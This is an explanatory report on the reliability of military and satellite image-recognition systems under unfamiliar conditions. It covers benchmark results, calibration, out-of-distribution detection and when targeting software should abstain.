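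An army with a few real images can first train a network on simulated ones, then fine-tune it (continue training it) on the real ones. In *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning* (2023), Raeker, Hill and colleagues found that this cut the number of real images needed by more than half. The reduction was smaller when the simulation matched the real vehicles poorly, as it probably would for an unfamiliar enemy's vehicles.

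The best recent scores without any real training images are somewhat below 90%. In 2025, Camus and colleagues trained networks on images from both simulators and reached 88% on MSTAR, using one 3D model per vehicle type and no adjustment to the real vehicles. They report similar results on a second set of real images that the team had never seen, taken with another radar and showing other vehicles, which makes it less likely that they had simply tuned their methods to MSTAR. In 2026, networks trained on images from Salsa alone, with randomized ground, reached 87%. Most of the researchers work for Scalian DS, which develops both simulators, and the French defense ministry funded the work.

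Many of the remaining errors would not lead to wrongful targeting. In the 2025 test, for example, the networks labeled 20% of the T-72 images as T-62s, which are also tanks. They recognized the bulldozer 99% of the time. The truck is more worrying, because they recognized it only about 84% of the time and labeled the rest of its images as either the bulldozer or one of eight combat vehicles.

### Why simulated test images are not enough

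The people who build a simulator choose what varies in it. Suppose u stands for everything they vary, such as the viewing angle and the roughness of the ground, and v for everything they leave fixed at some value v₀, such as the position of the turret. If L(u, v) is the network's error rate under those conditions, a simulated test measures the first of these averages, while the army needs the second:

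simulated error = E[L(u, v₀)]

real error = E[L(u, v)]

More simulated test images give a more precise estimate of the first average, but they don't measure the effect of changing v. The second average also depends on how often each condition occurs in the new theater, which the engineers may not know. Even for the conditions in u, the simulator's simplified physics may produce the wrong image, and a test set from the same simulator contains the same error.

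In 2026, Camus and colleagues simulated a counterpart to each image in the real MSTAR test set, with newly generated ground, and altered the simulated images to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Their networks scored about 94% on these images but 87% on the real ones, so the error rate was about twice as high on real images. The researchers could measure this difference only because MSTAR supplied real images for comparison.

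Simulated tests are still useful for finding weaknesses that engineers have thought of. In the same study, networks trained on one kind of ground lost nearly 4 points on average when the simulated ground changed, and randomizing the ground during training removed most of that loss. The researchers plan to add turning turrets, removable fuel tanks, trees and bushes. Until they do, tests in the simulator can't reveal failures in woodland, the hardest setting for most networks in the ATRNet-STAR tests, or failures caused by armor that crews add in the field.

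The same difficulty arises with sonar. Park and Williams write in *Utility of modeling and simulation in data starved scenarios* that simulated data often lack the noise, interference and distortions of real recordings unless someone deliberately adds them. They checked their own simulated sonar images by training networks to distinguish them from real ones, a method that also requires real recordings.

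A test also needs to include civilian objects from the new theater. All ten vehicle types in SAMPLE are military, so a network that has to choose among them would label a bus as one of them. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio added the other MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, partly to test how software handles types outside its library. Engineers could also simulate local buses and farm trucks, but they would first have to find out what people there drive.

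Even that would test only part of the system. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, note that a complete system must first find possible targets in a large scene and discard false alarms. The images in SAMPLE and MSTAR's vehicle tests are centered on a vehicle, so scores on these tests don't show how often the software would mark a shed as a target or miss a vehicle altogether.

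An army that obtains a few real images from a new theater therefore has to decide whether to train on them or keep them for testing. Camus and colleagues suggest that real images are more useful for adjusting the simulator and validating the network than for training it. About ten test images would reveal a drop in accuracy like the one from 91% to 20%, but detecting a drop from 91% to 85% would take hundreds. Images used to adjust the simulator can't also be used to test the resulting network independently.

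## Satellite image benchmarks: accuracy across continents and disasters

Armies rarely publish test results for systems such as Project Maven, let alone results by region. Civilian researchers working with satellite images publish their results, usually with the images and labels. Their datasets cover far more of the world than MSTAR's two American sites, so they provide the best-controlled evidence on how accuracy changes from place to place.

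### Five regions over sixteen years

The Functional Map of the World is a collection of more than a million satellite images taken in over 200 countries between 2002 and 2018. Each image has one of 62 labels for building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, turned part of this collection into a test called FMoW-WILDS. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. One test set comes from the same years, and another has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The test sets contain no sites from the training set, but every set includes all five regions of the world.

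The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. Its accuracy was as follows.

| Region | Images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
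| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

Average accuracy fell by only 7 points, but accuracy in Africa fell from about 70% to about 32%. The average hides this drop because, judging by these figures, only about a tenth of the newer images come from Africa. *WILDS* therefore also reports accuracy in the lowest-scoring region, which fell from about 58% (Europe) to 32% (Africa). *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found that Africa was generally the worst region in its experiments on this benchmark.

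Africa had been one of the two regions where the network was most accurate on the older images, so someone who checked each region in 2013 would have had no reason to worry about its accuracy there.

Oceania had even fewer training images than Africa, yet accuracy there remained the highest of any region, so a shortage of images doesn't fully explain the drop in Africa. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania look more like those in well-covered regions, while Africa is more distinctive and may have changed faster. Prevalence shift may also contribute, since African images show more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. The researchers found no sharp change in accuracy when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014.

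These causes are hard to separate after the fact. *RSPDBench* (2026) reports the same problem with satellite benchmarks in general, because they typically vary several factors at once. *OT on the Map* (2026) limits the effect of time by using only images from 2016 and 2017. It also compares countries instead of continents, because places within a continent differ so much. The 32% for Africa is an average, and accuracy in some African countries could be well below it.

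Much of the accuracy loss on the newer African images came from outdated training data rather than from the images being harder to classify. *WILDS* tested this by replacing half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. Worst-region accuracy on the same test images rose from 32% to 49%, while accuracy on the older images fell by less than one percentage point. By contrast, three training methods meant to make networks less sensitive to distribution shift (CORAL, IRM and group DRO) left worst-region accuracy at 30% to 32%.

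Another *WILDS* benchmark tests object detection, which is closer to target recognition. The task is to find heads of wheat in overhead photographs of fields. A detector trained only on European fields scored 49.6% on fields in North America and Australia. When photographs from the new fields replaced some of the European ones in training, it scored 63.3% on the same test photographs. The improvement ranged from about 1 point for one Canadian set of photographs to 31 points for an American one, and the researchers could not say which factors mattered most.

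### From natural disasters to Mariupol

Wars also change what buildings look like. *xBD* (2019) introduced a dataset for training software to assess building damage after natural disasters, so that relief agencies know where to send help. The dataset covers more than 800,000 buildings and 19 disasters around the world, according to *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024). Each location has one satellite image from before the disaster and one from after, and each building has one of four labels: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. The dataset accompanied a competition called xView2, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit promoted.

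Risso and colleagues tested four networks from the winning xView2 entry on war damage in the Ukrainian city of Mariupol. At this stage, the networks had been trained only on natural disasters. The test compared an image from July 2021 with one from August 2022 and covered 6,310 buildings in the most affected 16 square kilometers. The labels for 2,405 buildings came from UN analysts' damage assessments, and civil engineers labeled the rest from the images.

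The researchers then trained the networks on Mariupol itself. They divided the area into quarters, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each quarter had served as the test. They scored each damage level with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct detections of that damage level, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. F1 is 100% only if there are no false alarms or misses.

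| Network | Three damage levels, before and after local training | Moderate damage only | Severe damage or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38% → 59% | 31% → 72% | 44% → 54% |
| DualPathNet | 39% → 55% | 32% → 72% | 43% → 56% |
| SEResNeXt | 47% → 46% | 42% → 70% | 49% → 30% |
| SENet | 43% → 42% | 42% → 67% | 46% → 32% |

All four networks became much better at recognizing moderate damage, which Risso and colleagues attribute to the difference between war damage and disaster damage. But two became worse at recognizing severe damage, and their overall scores did not improve. The researchers think SENet, the largest of the four, had too little local data to learn from. An army that retrained its software on images from a new theater could likewise fix one kind of error and introduce another.

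For ResNet, training on three quarters of the Mariupol area, or very roughly 4,700 buildings, helped far more than training on xBD's 800,000 buildings from disasters elsewhere. A version trained only on Mariupol scored 56%, compared with 59% for one trained on xBD first and then on Mariupol.

The study gives no comparable scores on xBD, so we can't tell how much accuracy the networks lost by moving from disasters to war. Some of the difficulty may also have come from the change of satellite, since the Mariupol images came from Airbus and the xBD images from Maxar. The size of the improvement depends on the measure. ResNet's balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that it identified correctly, rose only from 74% to 79%. The score of 59% came from testing on one quarter of Mariupol after training on the other three, and it could easily be lower in another city.

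Damage is also much rarer in most of Ukraine than in the worst-hit part of Mariupol. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) used satellite radar to estimate that about 2.7% of the country's buildings, or more than 400,000, had probably been damaged in the first two years of the war. A network tuned to Mariupol would therefore lose precision when applied across the country, from the lower prevalence of damage alone.

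### Clear days, fog and rainy nights

*RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes in weather affect detectors fast enough for live video. It used road scenes instead of satellite images, with seven kinds of object: people, riders, cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorcycles. The training set contained 19,395 images, all taken on clear days.

The researchers measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines a detector's precision with the share of objects it finds, over all confidence thresholds, and averages the result across the kinds of object. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. RF-DETR-L, the best of the existing detectors they tested, had these results:

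| Conditions | mAP | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 68.6% | 8.6% |
| Clear night | 56.4% | 11.9% |
| Rain at dusk | 52.6% | 16.9% |
| Fog by day | 48.2% | 28.6% |
| Rain at night | 33.5% | 26.7% |

Zhang and colleagues also gradually degraded clear-day images to see which errors increased. The detectors missed more and more objects, but they rarely confused one kind of object with another, and false alarms fell slightly. If a military detector behaved this way, its operator would see fewer false alarms than usual while the detector missed more of the people near a target.

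Part of the problem is that these detectors often rely on a few small details of an object. Covering or blurring those details sharply reduced the detectors' confidence, but doing the same to random areas of similar size made almost no difference. Training a detector to use more parts of each object reduced the share of objects it missed on rainy nights from 26.7% to 21.6% and raised its mAP in those conditions to 39.0%, still about 30 points below its score on clear days.

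mAP alone would not have revealed that most of the new errors were misses. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend measuring separately how many objects a detector finds, how well it classifies objects when given the correct boxes, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Whether large pretrained models have closed the gap

The networks in FMoW-WILDS and the Mariupol study are small by current standards. Larger models, often called foundation models, are first trained on huge and varied collections of images. One might expect them to lose less accuracy in a new place, since their training images cover more of the world.

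The model that researchers have tested most often on these benchmarks is CLIP, a vision-language model. It learns from captioned pictures to convert images and text into lists of numbers, so that the lists for a picture and its matching caption are close together. It can classify a picture without further training ("zero-shot") by choosing the closest of several phrases, such as "a photo of a shopping mall". Engineers can also fine-tune it on labeled examples.

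*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning one version of CLIP on FMoW-WILDS. The first row below is for the older network from *WILDS*.

| Model | Average on 2002–2013 images | Worst region on 2016–2018 images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 59.7% | 32.3% | 27.4 |
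| CLIP without fine-tuning | 20.4% | 18.7% | 1.7 |
| CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning | 68.6% | 40.2% | 28.4 |
| Average of the original and fine-tuned CLIP | 61.5% | 40.3% | 21.2 |
| CLIP with the best fine-tuning | 69.2% | 42.8% | 26.4 |

Fine-tuned CLIP improved accuracy in the worst region by about 10 points, but accuracy on the older images improved by almost as much, so the gap between them barely changed. A small gap can also result from poor accuracy overall. Without fine-tuning, CLIP had almost no gap because it was wrong about four times in five everywhere.

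The best fine-tuning method on this benchmark penalizes CLIP for using internal features that the original model did not use for the same image. A simpler method that penalizes any change to the model's internal representation of an image did equally well. Both are meant to preserve what CLIP learned before fine-tuning. Preserving this knowledge matters more for ordinary photographs. Conventional fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on a standard photograph test from 68% to 81% but left its average on four altered versions of the test at about 59%. The first method raised that average to about 65%.

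Adapting the model to the new place has brought modest gains so far. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) improved worst-region accuracy over an earlier adaptation method by 3.1 points with the version of CLIP that Morelli and colleagues used, and by 0.3 points with a larger version. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, give the model each image's location and report the best results to date on two *WILDS* datasets.

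If an army has no images from the new theater, it may still be able to describe the place in words. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, use CLIP to convert a description such as "night-time driving in snow" into a vector φ. During training, they shift the features z of each image toward it:

z′ = (z − μ) + φ

Here μ is the average of the features in a batch of training images. They then keep the directions in which the shifted features vary most and train the model on a mixture of the original and adjusted features. They report better results than earlier methods in classification and detection. However, a description can only include differences that someone knows about, so "snowy forest" would leave out the fact that local farmers drive old army trucks.

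Models pretrained specifically on satellite images have similar limits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared many of them under simulated changes in the images and found that their ranking shifted substantially under most of the conditions it tested. A buyer who chose the best model on clean images might therefore get one of the weaker ones for a particular theater. *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) tested one such model, Prithvi 2.0, on images of floods. In the model's feature space, images from regions held out of the training set were on average 6.4 units from the nearest training image, compared with 4.0 for ordinary test images. The new regions thus still differed from the training data despite pretraining, though distance in feature space is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

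CLIP also detects unfamiliar satellite images poorly. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP-based methods did little better than the baseline at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images in the Functional Map of the World dataset. Training on a few labeled examples improved classification accuracy, but methods without that training detected unfamiliar images better.

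Even the gains may be somewhat overstated. The Functional Map of the World dates from 2018, so a model pretrained on a large set of internet images may have been trained on some of the test images, or on other pictures of the same sites, which would make the test too easy. CLIP's score of 20% without fine-tuning suggests that it had not memorized the answers, but earlier exposure to the images could still raise its score after fine-tuning. Models can also guess some answers from background knowledge. *EarthRecord* (2026) notes that models can answer visual questions without the image, which is why some benchmarks include a control test with no image. For a new theater, the safest test images are those taken after the model's training ended.

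### From land use and damage to weapons

None of these percentages can be used to estimate how accurate a weapon would be. Choosing among 62 uses for a building is a different task from finding a small vehicle under trees, and houses differ more between Africa and Europe than T-72s, which look much the same in both. Accuracy may therefore drop less between regions for military vehicles than it does in FMoW-WILDS. But the software must also avoid marking local buses, farm trucks and buildings as targets, and these vary from place to place, so false alarms could still multiply.

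The benchmarks also don't test software against an enemy who tries to fool it. FMoW-WILDS shows undisguised sites such as shopping malls, so models lose accuracy on it only because of ordinary differences between places and years.

A land-use label gives a building's purpose, which may not determine whether an army can lawfully attack it. If soldiers move into a school, a network that still labels it a school is correct by the benchmark's standards. This is concept shift, and better accuracy across continents would not solve it.

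Damage labels have a more direct military use, since an army that rarely inspects the sites it strikes could use damage maps to look for unintended harm. But before local training, the networks tested on Mariupol generally did worst on moderate damage. An army that used them to count damaged homes would get some of its least reliable counts for moderately damaged houses near the one it hit.

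## The Air Force test of 2021: confident errors, unfamiliar inputs and abstention

Satellite benchmarks measure how much accuracy a model can lose in a new place, but most don't report whether its confidence also falls. In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test in which a target recognition program became much less accurate but remained highly confident.

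Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Simpson's account. The experimental program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing it at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but estimated its own accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

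This is an official's spoken summary, and the Air Force published no data with it. Simpson didn't say how many images the test used or how the engineers calculated either percentage. The 25% could be the share of the program's detections that were real missiles, or the share of real missiles that it detected. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change caused the errors. We also don't know whether the program mistook any civilian object for a missile.

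Later retellings added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly called the missile surface-to-air, and Military Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One described only a test. The case is a useful example of silent failure, but it does not show how common such failures are.

### How far the confidence was from the accuracy

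Engineers measure calibration by sorting detections into groups with similar confidence scores. For each group b, they compare the average score s_b with the share a_b that was correct, and then average the differences over all n detections:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) |a_b − s_b|

If Simpson's 90% was the average score and 25% was the share of detections that were correct, the calibration error was at least 65 percentage points. An operator who trusted the scores would expect nine in ten detections to be correct, when only two or three would be.

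A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Engineers choose the constant using labeled images, so one that works for oblique views may be wrong for overhead views. With labeled overhead images, they could bring the scores down toward 25%, but the program would still be wrong three times in four. If operators saw only detections above 0.8, the corrected program would show them almost nothing. Good calibration would then have the same effect as abstention, in which a system does not classify or engage and someone else takes the case or calls off the attack.

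### Why networks are confident about unfamiliar images

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a raw score f_k(x), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

These probabilities always add up to one across the classes the engineers chose, so "none of these" is not a possible answer unless they included it. They depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a logit lead of 2 gives the top class 88%, a lead of 4 gives it 98%, and a lead of 10 gives it more than 99.99%.

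Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this lead almost always becomes large far from the training data. Their result covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function, f(x) = Vx + a. If we multiply an image x by an ever larger number t, the result eventually stays in one region. The lead of class i over class j is then

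t(V_i − V_j)·x + (a_i − a_j)

The lead grows in proportion to t, and the top probability approaches 100%, unless (V_i − V_j)·x is zero for the leading classes.

Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't move arbitrarily far in this way. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this also limits how high confidence can go. A missile seen from overhead isn't just a brighter version of one seen from the side, so the theorem doesn't explain Simpson's 90%. It does show that standard training gives a network no general tendency to become less certain as inputs become less familiar.

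Another explanation applies more directly to ordinary pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. Training a network to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn how either differs from a dog. If a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network may confidently label it a truck. Similarly, a network that recognizes missile launchers by their length and number of wheels could confidently label a logging truck a missile launcher.

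### Ways to flag an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how familiar it appears. Engineers use familiar images to set a cutoff, often one that 95% of those images pass, and the system flags any input that scores below it.

The simplest detector flags images with a low maximum softmax score, max_k p_k(x), which is the probability the model assigns to its top class. It needs no extra training, but it relies on the same confidence that was misleading in Simpson's test.

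The energy score also uses the size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Two images with logits of (10, 2) and (3, −5) get identical softmax probabilities, but their energies are about −10 and −3. The detector flags the second image because higher energy is a sign that the input is unfamiliar. However, an unfamiliar image can also produce large logits, and it then passes because its energy is low.

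Li and colleagues tested these and similar scores on 14 networks trained on ordinary photographs. With the cutoff set to pass 95% of familiar images, the detectors also passed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images showing several objects often had uncertain labels and were hard to separate from unfamiliar images. A military detector might likewise flag a familiar truck half hidden by a wall and pass an unfamiliar vehicle in the open.

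Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The network converts an image into a list of numbers e(x) just before it chooses a class, and engineers record the average μ_c of these lists for each class c. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, which adjusts for how much they normally vary. A simpler method measures the distance to the nearest training images. Neither method works if the network never learned the features that make the new object different. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, the Mahalanobis distance ranked an image of a dog as less familiar than an image from one of those three classes only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

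An ensemble is several networks, usually trained from different random starting points. If one gives 99% to "tank" and another gives 99% to "truck", their disagreement is a warning. But if both learned to recognize the same patch of ground, they may give the same wrong answer. Training the networks on more of the old data also tends to reduce their disagreement, even though the new theater is no more familiar. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles useful for testing a system before use but insufficient for most safety-critical decisions during operations.

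Developers can also show the network unfamiliar objects during training and teach it to be uncertain about them. This improved detection of unfamiliar objects on most of Li and colleagues' tests, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects. Adding an "other" class helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar objects the network saw later. A network given cups and skyscrapers as examples detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. An army that knows which buses and farm trucks are common in a new theater could add them as examples, but this would give little protection against vehicles it hadn't thought of.

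### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels, chosen so that the set contains the right one with a stated probability. Engineers set aside n labeled images and compute a score for each,

s_i = 1 − p(y_i|x_i)

which is high when the network gave the true label y_i a low probability. They sort the scores and take as their cutoff q the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. For a new image, the set C(x) contains every label y for which 1 − p(y|x) ≤ q. The guarantee is

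P(y_new ∈ C(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 images and α = 0.1, for example, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new image is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore falls among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. This works for any network, although a poor one will produce large sets. A system could act when the set contains one label and refer the case to a person when it contains both "launcher" and "truck".

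Images from a new theater are generally not exchangeable with images from the old one, so the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose engineers had calibrated Simpson's program on oblique views and obtained q = 0.2, so that the set included any label with a probability of at least 80%. If the program then assigned 90% probability to its answer on each overhead image, every set would contain only that answer. The sets would contain the right label about 25% of the time, instead of the 90% for which they were calibrated.

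Recalibrating on labeled images from the new theater would restore the guarantee there. Without labels, a weighted version of conformal prediction can correct for covariate shift, but it needs the ratio p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is hard to estimate for images. Even a valid guarantee holds only on average across all images, so if civilian vehicles are few, the prediction sets could omit the right label for most of them and still meet the 90% target.

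### Results on radar and overhead images

The published experiment closest to Simpson's test used radar images. It appears in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), by Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, mainly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained 50 networks on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added, changing only the random starting weights. Their detector measured the distance from each image's features to those of the nearest training-type image and used a cutoff meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The ranges below cover the four networks they examined in detail.

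| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same kind of noise | 1% to 2% | 94% to 96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48% to 92% | 91% to 99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16% to 32% | 69% to 87% |
| Real, from 30° | 82% to 96% | 26% to 81% |
| Photographs of small objects, or random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The detector was excellent at rejecting images unrelated to the task. It was much worse at predicting whether a network would classify a vehicle correctly, since it flagged many clean simulated images that the networks recognized almost perfectly.

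At 30°, one network classified only 30 of 114 images correctly, or 26%, close to Simpson's 25%. The detector flagged 100 of the images, so it would have stopped most of the errors, but the network had also misclassified nine of the 14 images that the detector passed. Another network classified 92 of the 114 images correctly, and the detector flagged 109. An army relying on the flags would have seen nearly as many for the network that had failed as for the one that still worked fairly well.

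Across all 50 networks, the share of 30° images that passed had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.02). Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector can't replace measuring accuracy. The study doesn't report the networks' confidence scores, and the 30° test included only two vehicle types, so it doesn't replicate Simpson's test.

The flags were more informative for real images from similar angles. All four networks were 10 to 24 points more accurate on the images that passed. The detector could therefore help an analyst decide which detections to check first, though the rest could still be wrong.

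Unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes are a particular problem. In radar tests, *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found that more examples of the familiar vehicle types significantly improved detection of types held out of training, but made little difference for other unfamiliar images. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) warns that engineers usually tune the cutoff for flagging unfamiliar inputs on a few samples, and that it becomes less accurate as new kinds of unknown target appear.

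There is less evidence for satellite and aerial images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) says that detection in remote sensing has received relatively little attention. In *RS-OOD* (2025), Wang, Ji and colleagues consider existing methods poorly suited to remote sensing because data are scarce and scenes contain objects at many scales. They report that their own method, which combines images with text, consistently outperforms earlier ones. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), a detector had an average precision of 82% on road scenes in difficult conditions but 48% in an early test on overhead images. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the low score is consistent with the poor results of CLIP-based detectors on the Functional Map of the World.

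### When detection cannot be learned

Better engineering can improve these detectors, but theorists have shown that no method can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. Let π be the share of unfamiliar images that a system meets in use. The detector's overall error rate is

R = (1 − π)R_in + πR_out

where R_in is the share of familiar images that it flags and R_out is the share of unfamiliar images that it passes. Developers can estimate R_in from their own data. They can't estimate R_out without examples or assumptions about what the unfamiliar images will be.

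*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that detecting unfamiliar images can't be learned in general when they may overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a certain van is a rare version of a familiar class in one war but a new kind of vehicle in another. If the van never appears in the training data, the data could be the same for both wars. A learning algorithm would then produce the same detector for both, and it would be wrong about the van in one of them.

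Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can remain impossible to learn even if no image could be both familiar and unfamiliar and there is no fixed limit on the amount of training data. It becomes learnable if every familiar image is at least a fixed distance from every unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable when the new images have clearly different content and style.

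These results fit Rainey and colleagues' experiment, in which household objects were easy to reject. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this kind. A civilian truck may differ from an army truck only in small details, so an army can't assume that unfamiliar objects will look very different from those in the training data. In concept shift, such as when soldiers switch to civilian vans, the vans look the same as before.

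### What happens to a thousand detections

Even a good detector leaves some errors and creates a lot of work. Suppose a recognizer makes 1,000 detections, including 300 in unfamiliar conditions, where it is right about 25% of the time, as in Simpson's test. The table compares two detectors that both flag 5% of familiar cases. The weaker one misses 60% of the unfamiliar cases, roughly the average Li and colleagues found for softmax and energy scores on photographs.

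| | Flags 90% of unfamiliar cases | Flags 40% of unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases referred to a person | 270 | 120 |
| Familiar cases referred to a person | 35 | 35 |
| Total referred | 305 | 155 |
| Unfamiliar cases passed | 30 | 180 |
| Wrong among those passed | About 22 | 135 |

Without a detector, the recognizer would get about 225 of the 300 unfamiliar cases wrong, and all of those errors would pass. The better detector lets only about 22 of them through, but they are mixed in with 665 familiar cases that also pass, and their confidence scores may be just as high. The estimate of 22 assumes that the recognizer is equally accurate on the unfamiliar cases that pass and those that don't, which may not be true.

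The 305 referrals also need careful review, which would take about ten hours at two minutes each. Roughly 200 of them are wrong, so approving them all would undo most of the benefit, and rejecting them all would lose about 100 correct detections. To tell them apart, the analyst needs other evidence, such as video from another angle. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argues that operators can check AI's work when its use is narrow because they have a good intuition of what the results should look like. That intuition may be weaker in a theater that is new to the operators as well as the AI.

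Relaxing the detector to halve its 305 referrals would let many more errors pass, because 270 of those referrals are unfamiliar cases. A commander may want to do so because familiar conditions would produce only 50 referrals. Even if the relaxed detector flagged no familiar cases, it could refer at most 152 unfamiliar ones. At least 148 would pass, and about 111 of those would be wrong, five times as many as before.

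The weaker detector in the table refers half as many cases, which could make it look better to an overworked staff. A low referral rate can mean that conditions are familiar or that the detector doesn't work. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying in advance both how many unfamiliar inputs a detector must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. That would at least prevent a unit from relaxing the cutoff without anyone noticing that the detector no longer meets the requirement.

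The flags are also useful in aggregate. If the share of detections flagged rises from 5% to about 30%, that is clear evidence that conditions have changed, even if nobody knows which detections are wrong. The commander could suspend the system and have people check a sample of detections. But the flags cover only objects the recognizer has detected, so they can't be used to identify people it missed.

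### Abstention without a communication link

A weapon that has lost its link can't refer a case to anyone, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do with a flagged target. It might keep searching, return to base, land or destroy itself away from people, but abstention has to mean not attacking that target.

The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke with Military Times said they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator. The operator can make that decision only while able to see what the drone's camera shows. If jamming cuts the link, the company must either call off the attack or let the software complete it.

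An isolated weapon can't use the pooled referral rate either, but it can count its own flags. Its designers could make it stop attacking altogether after three or more flags in five detections. In the example above, that would happen about 0.1% of the time under familiar conditions and 99% of the time under unfamiliar ones. Five frames of the same truck wouldn't count as five detections, because they are likely to produce the same answer. If the weapon doesn't come back, the army may never learn that it stopped attacking, or why.

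Calling off an attack can also endanger people. A drone that turns back from a real rocket launcher may leave it free to fire on a town. If a system that defends a ship against incoming missiles abstains for even a few seconds, the crew could die. Hodge and colleagues' general advice is to connect each alarm to a specific response, such as alerting an operator or switching to a safer mode with reduced performance. Some defensive weapons, however, may have no safe mode.

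### Whether abstention makes the weapon useless

Armies want autonomous recognition largely for wars in which the enemy jams communications and the equipment is unfamiliar. A weapon that abstains whenever conditions are unfamiliar might do nothing in the wars it was bought for. Rainey and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Their more accurate network was right on 87 of the 109 flagged images at 30°, and a strict abstention rule would have discarded those 87 correct answers.

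The objection is much weaker when accuracy has collapsed. At 25% accuracy, abstaining on the 270 flagged cases in the example gives up about 67 correct detections and avoids about 203 wrong ones. If a weapon attacked in all 270 cases, three quarters of its attacks would be based on wrong detections. Some of those attacks might hit decoys or empty ground, which is also a military loss.

The detector can't show which of the two situations the army is in, so the army has to label some images from the new theater and measure how often the recognizer is right. If the recognizer is still accurate, engineers can add the new images to the detector's reference set so that it flags fewer images from the theater. If not, they can retrain the recognizer. Abstention should therefore become less of a burden as the army learns more about the theater.

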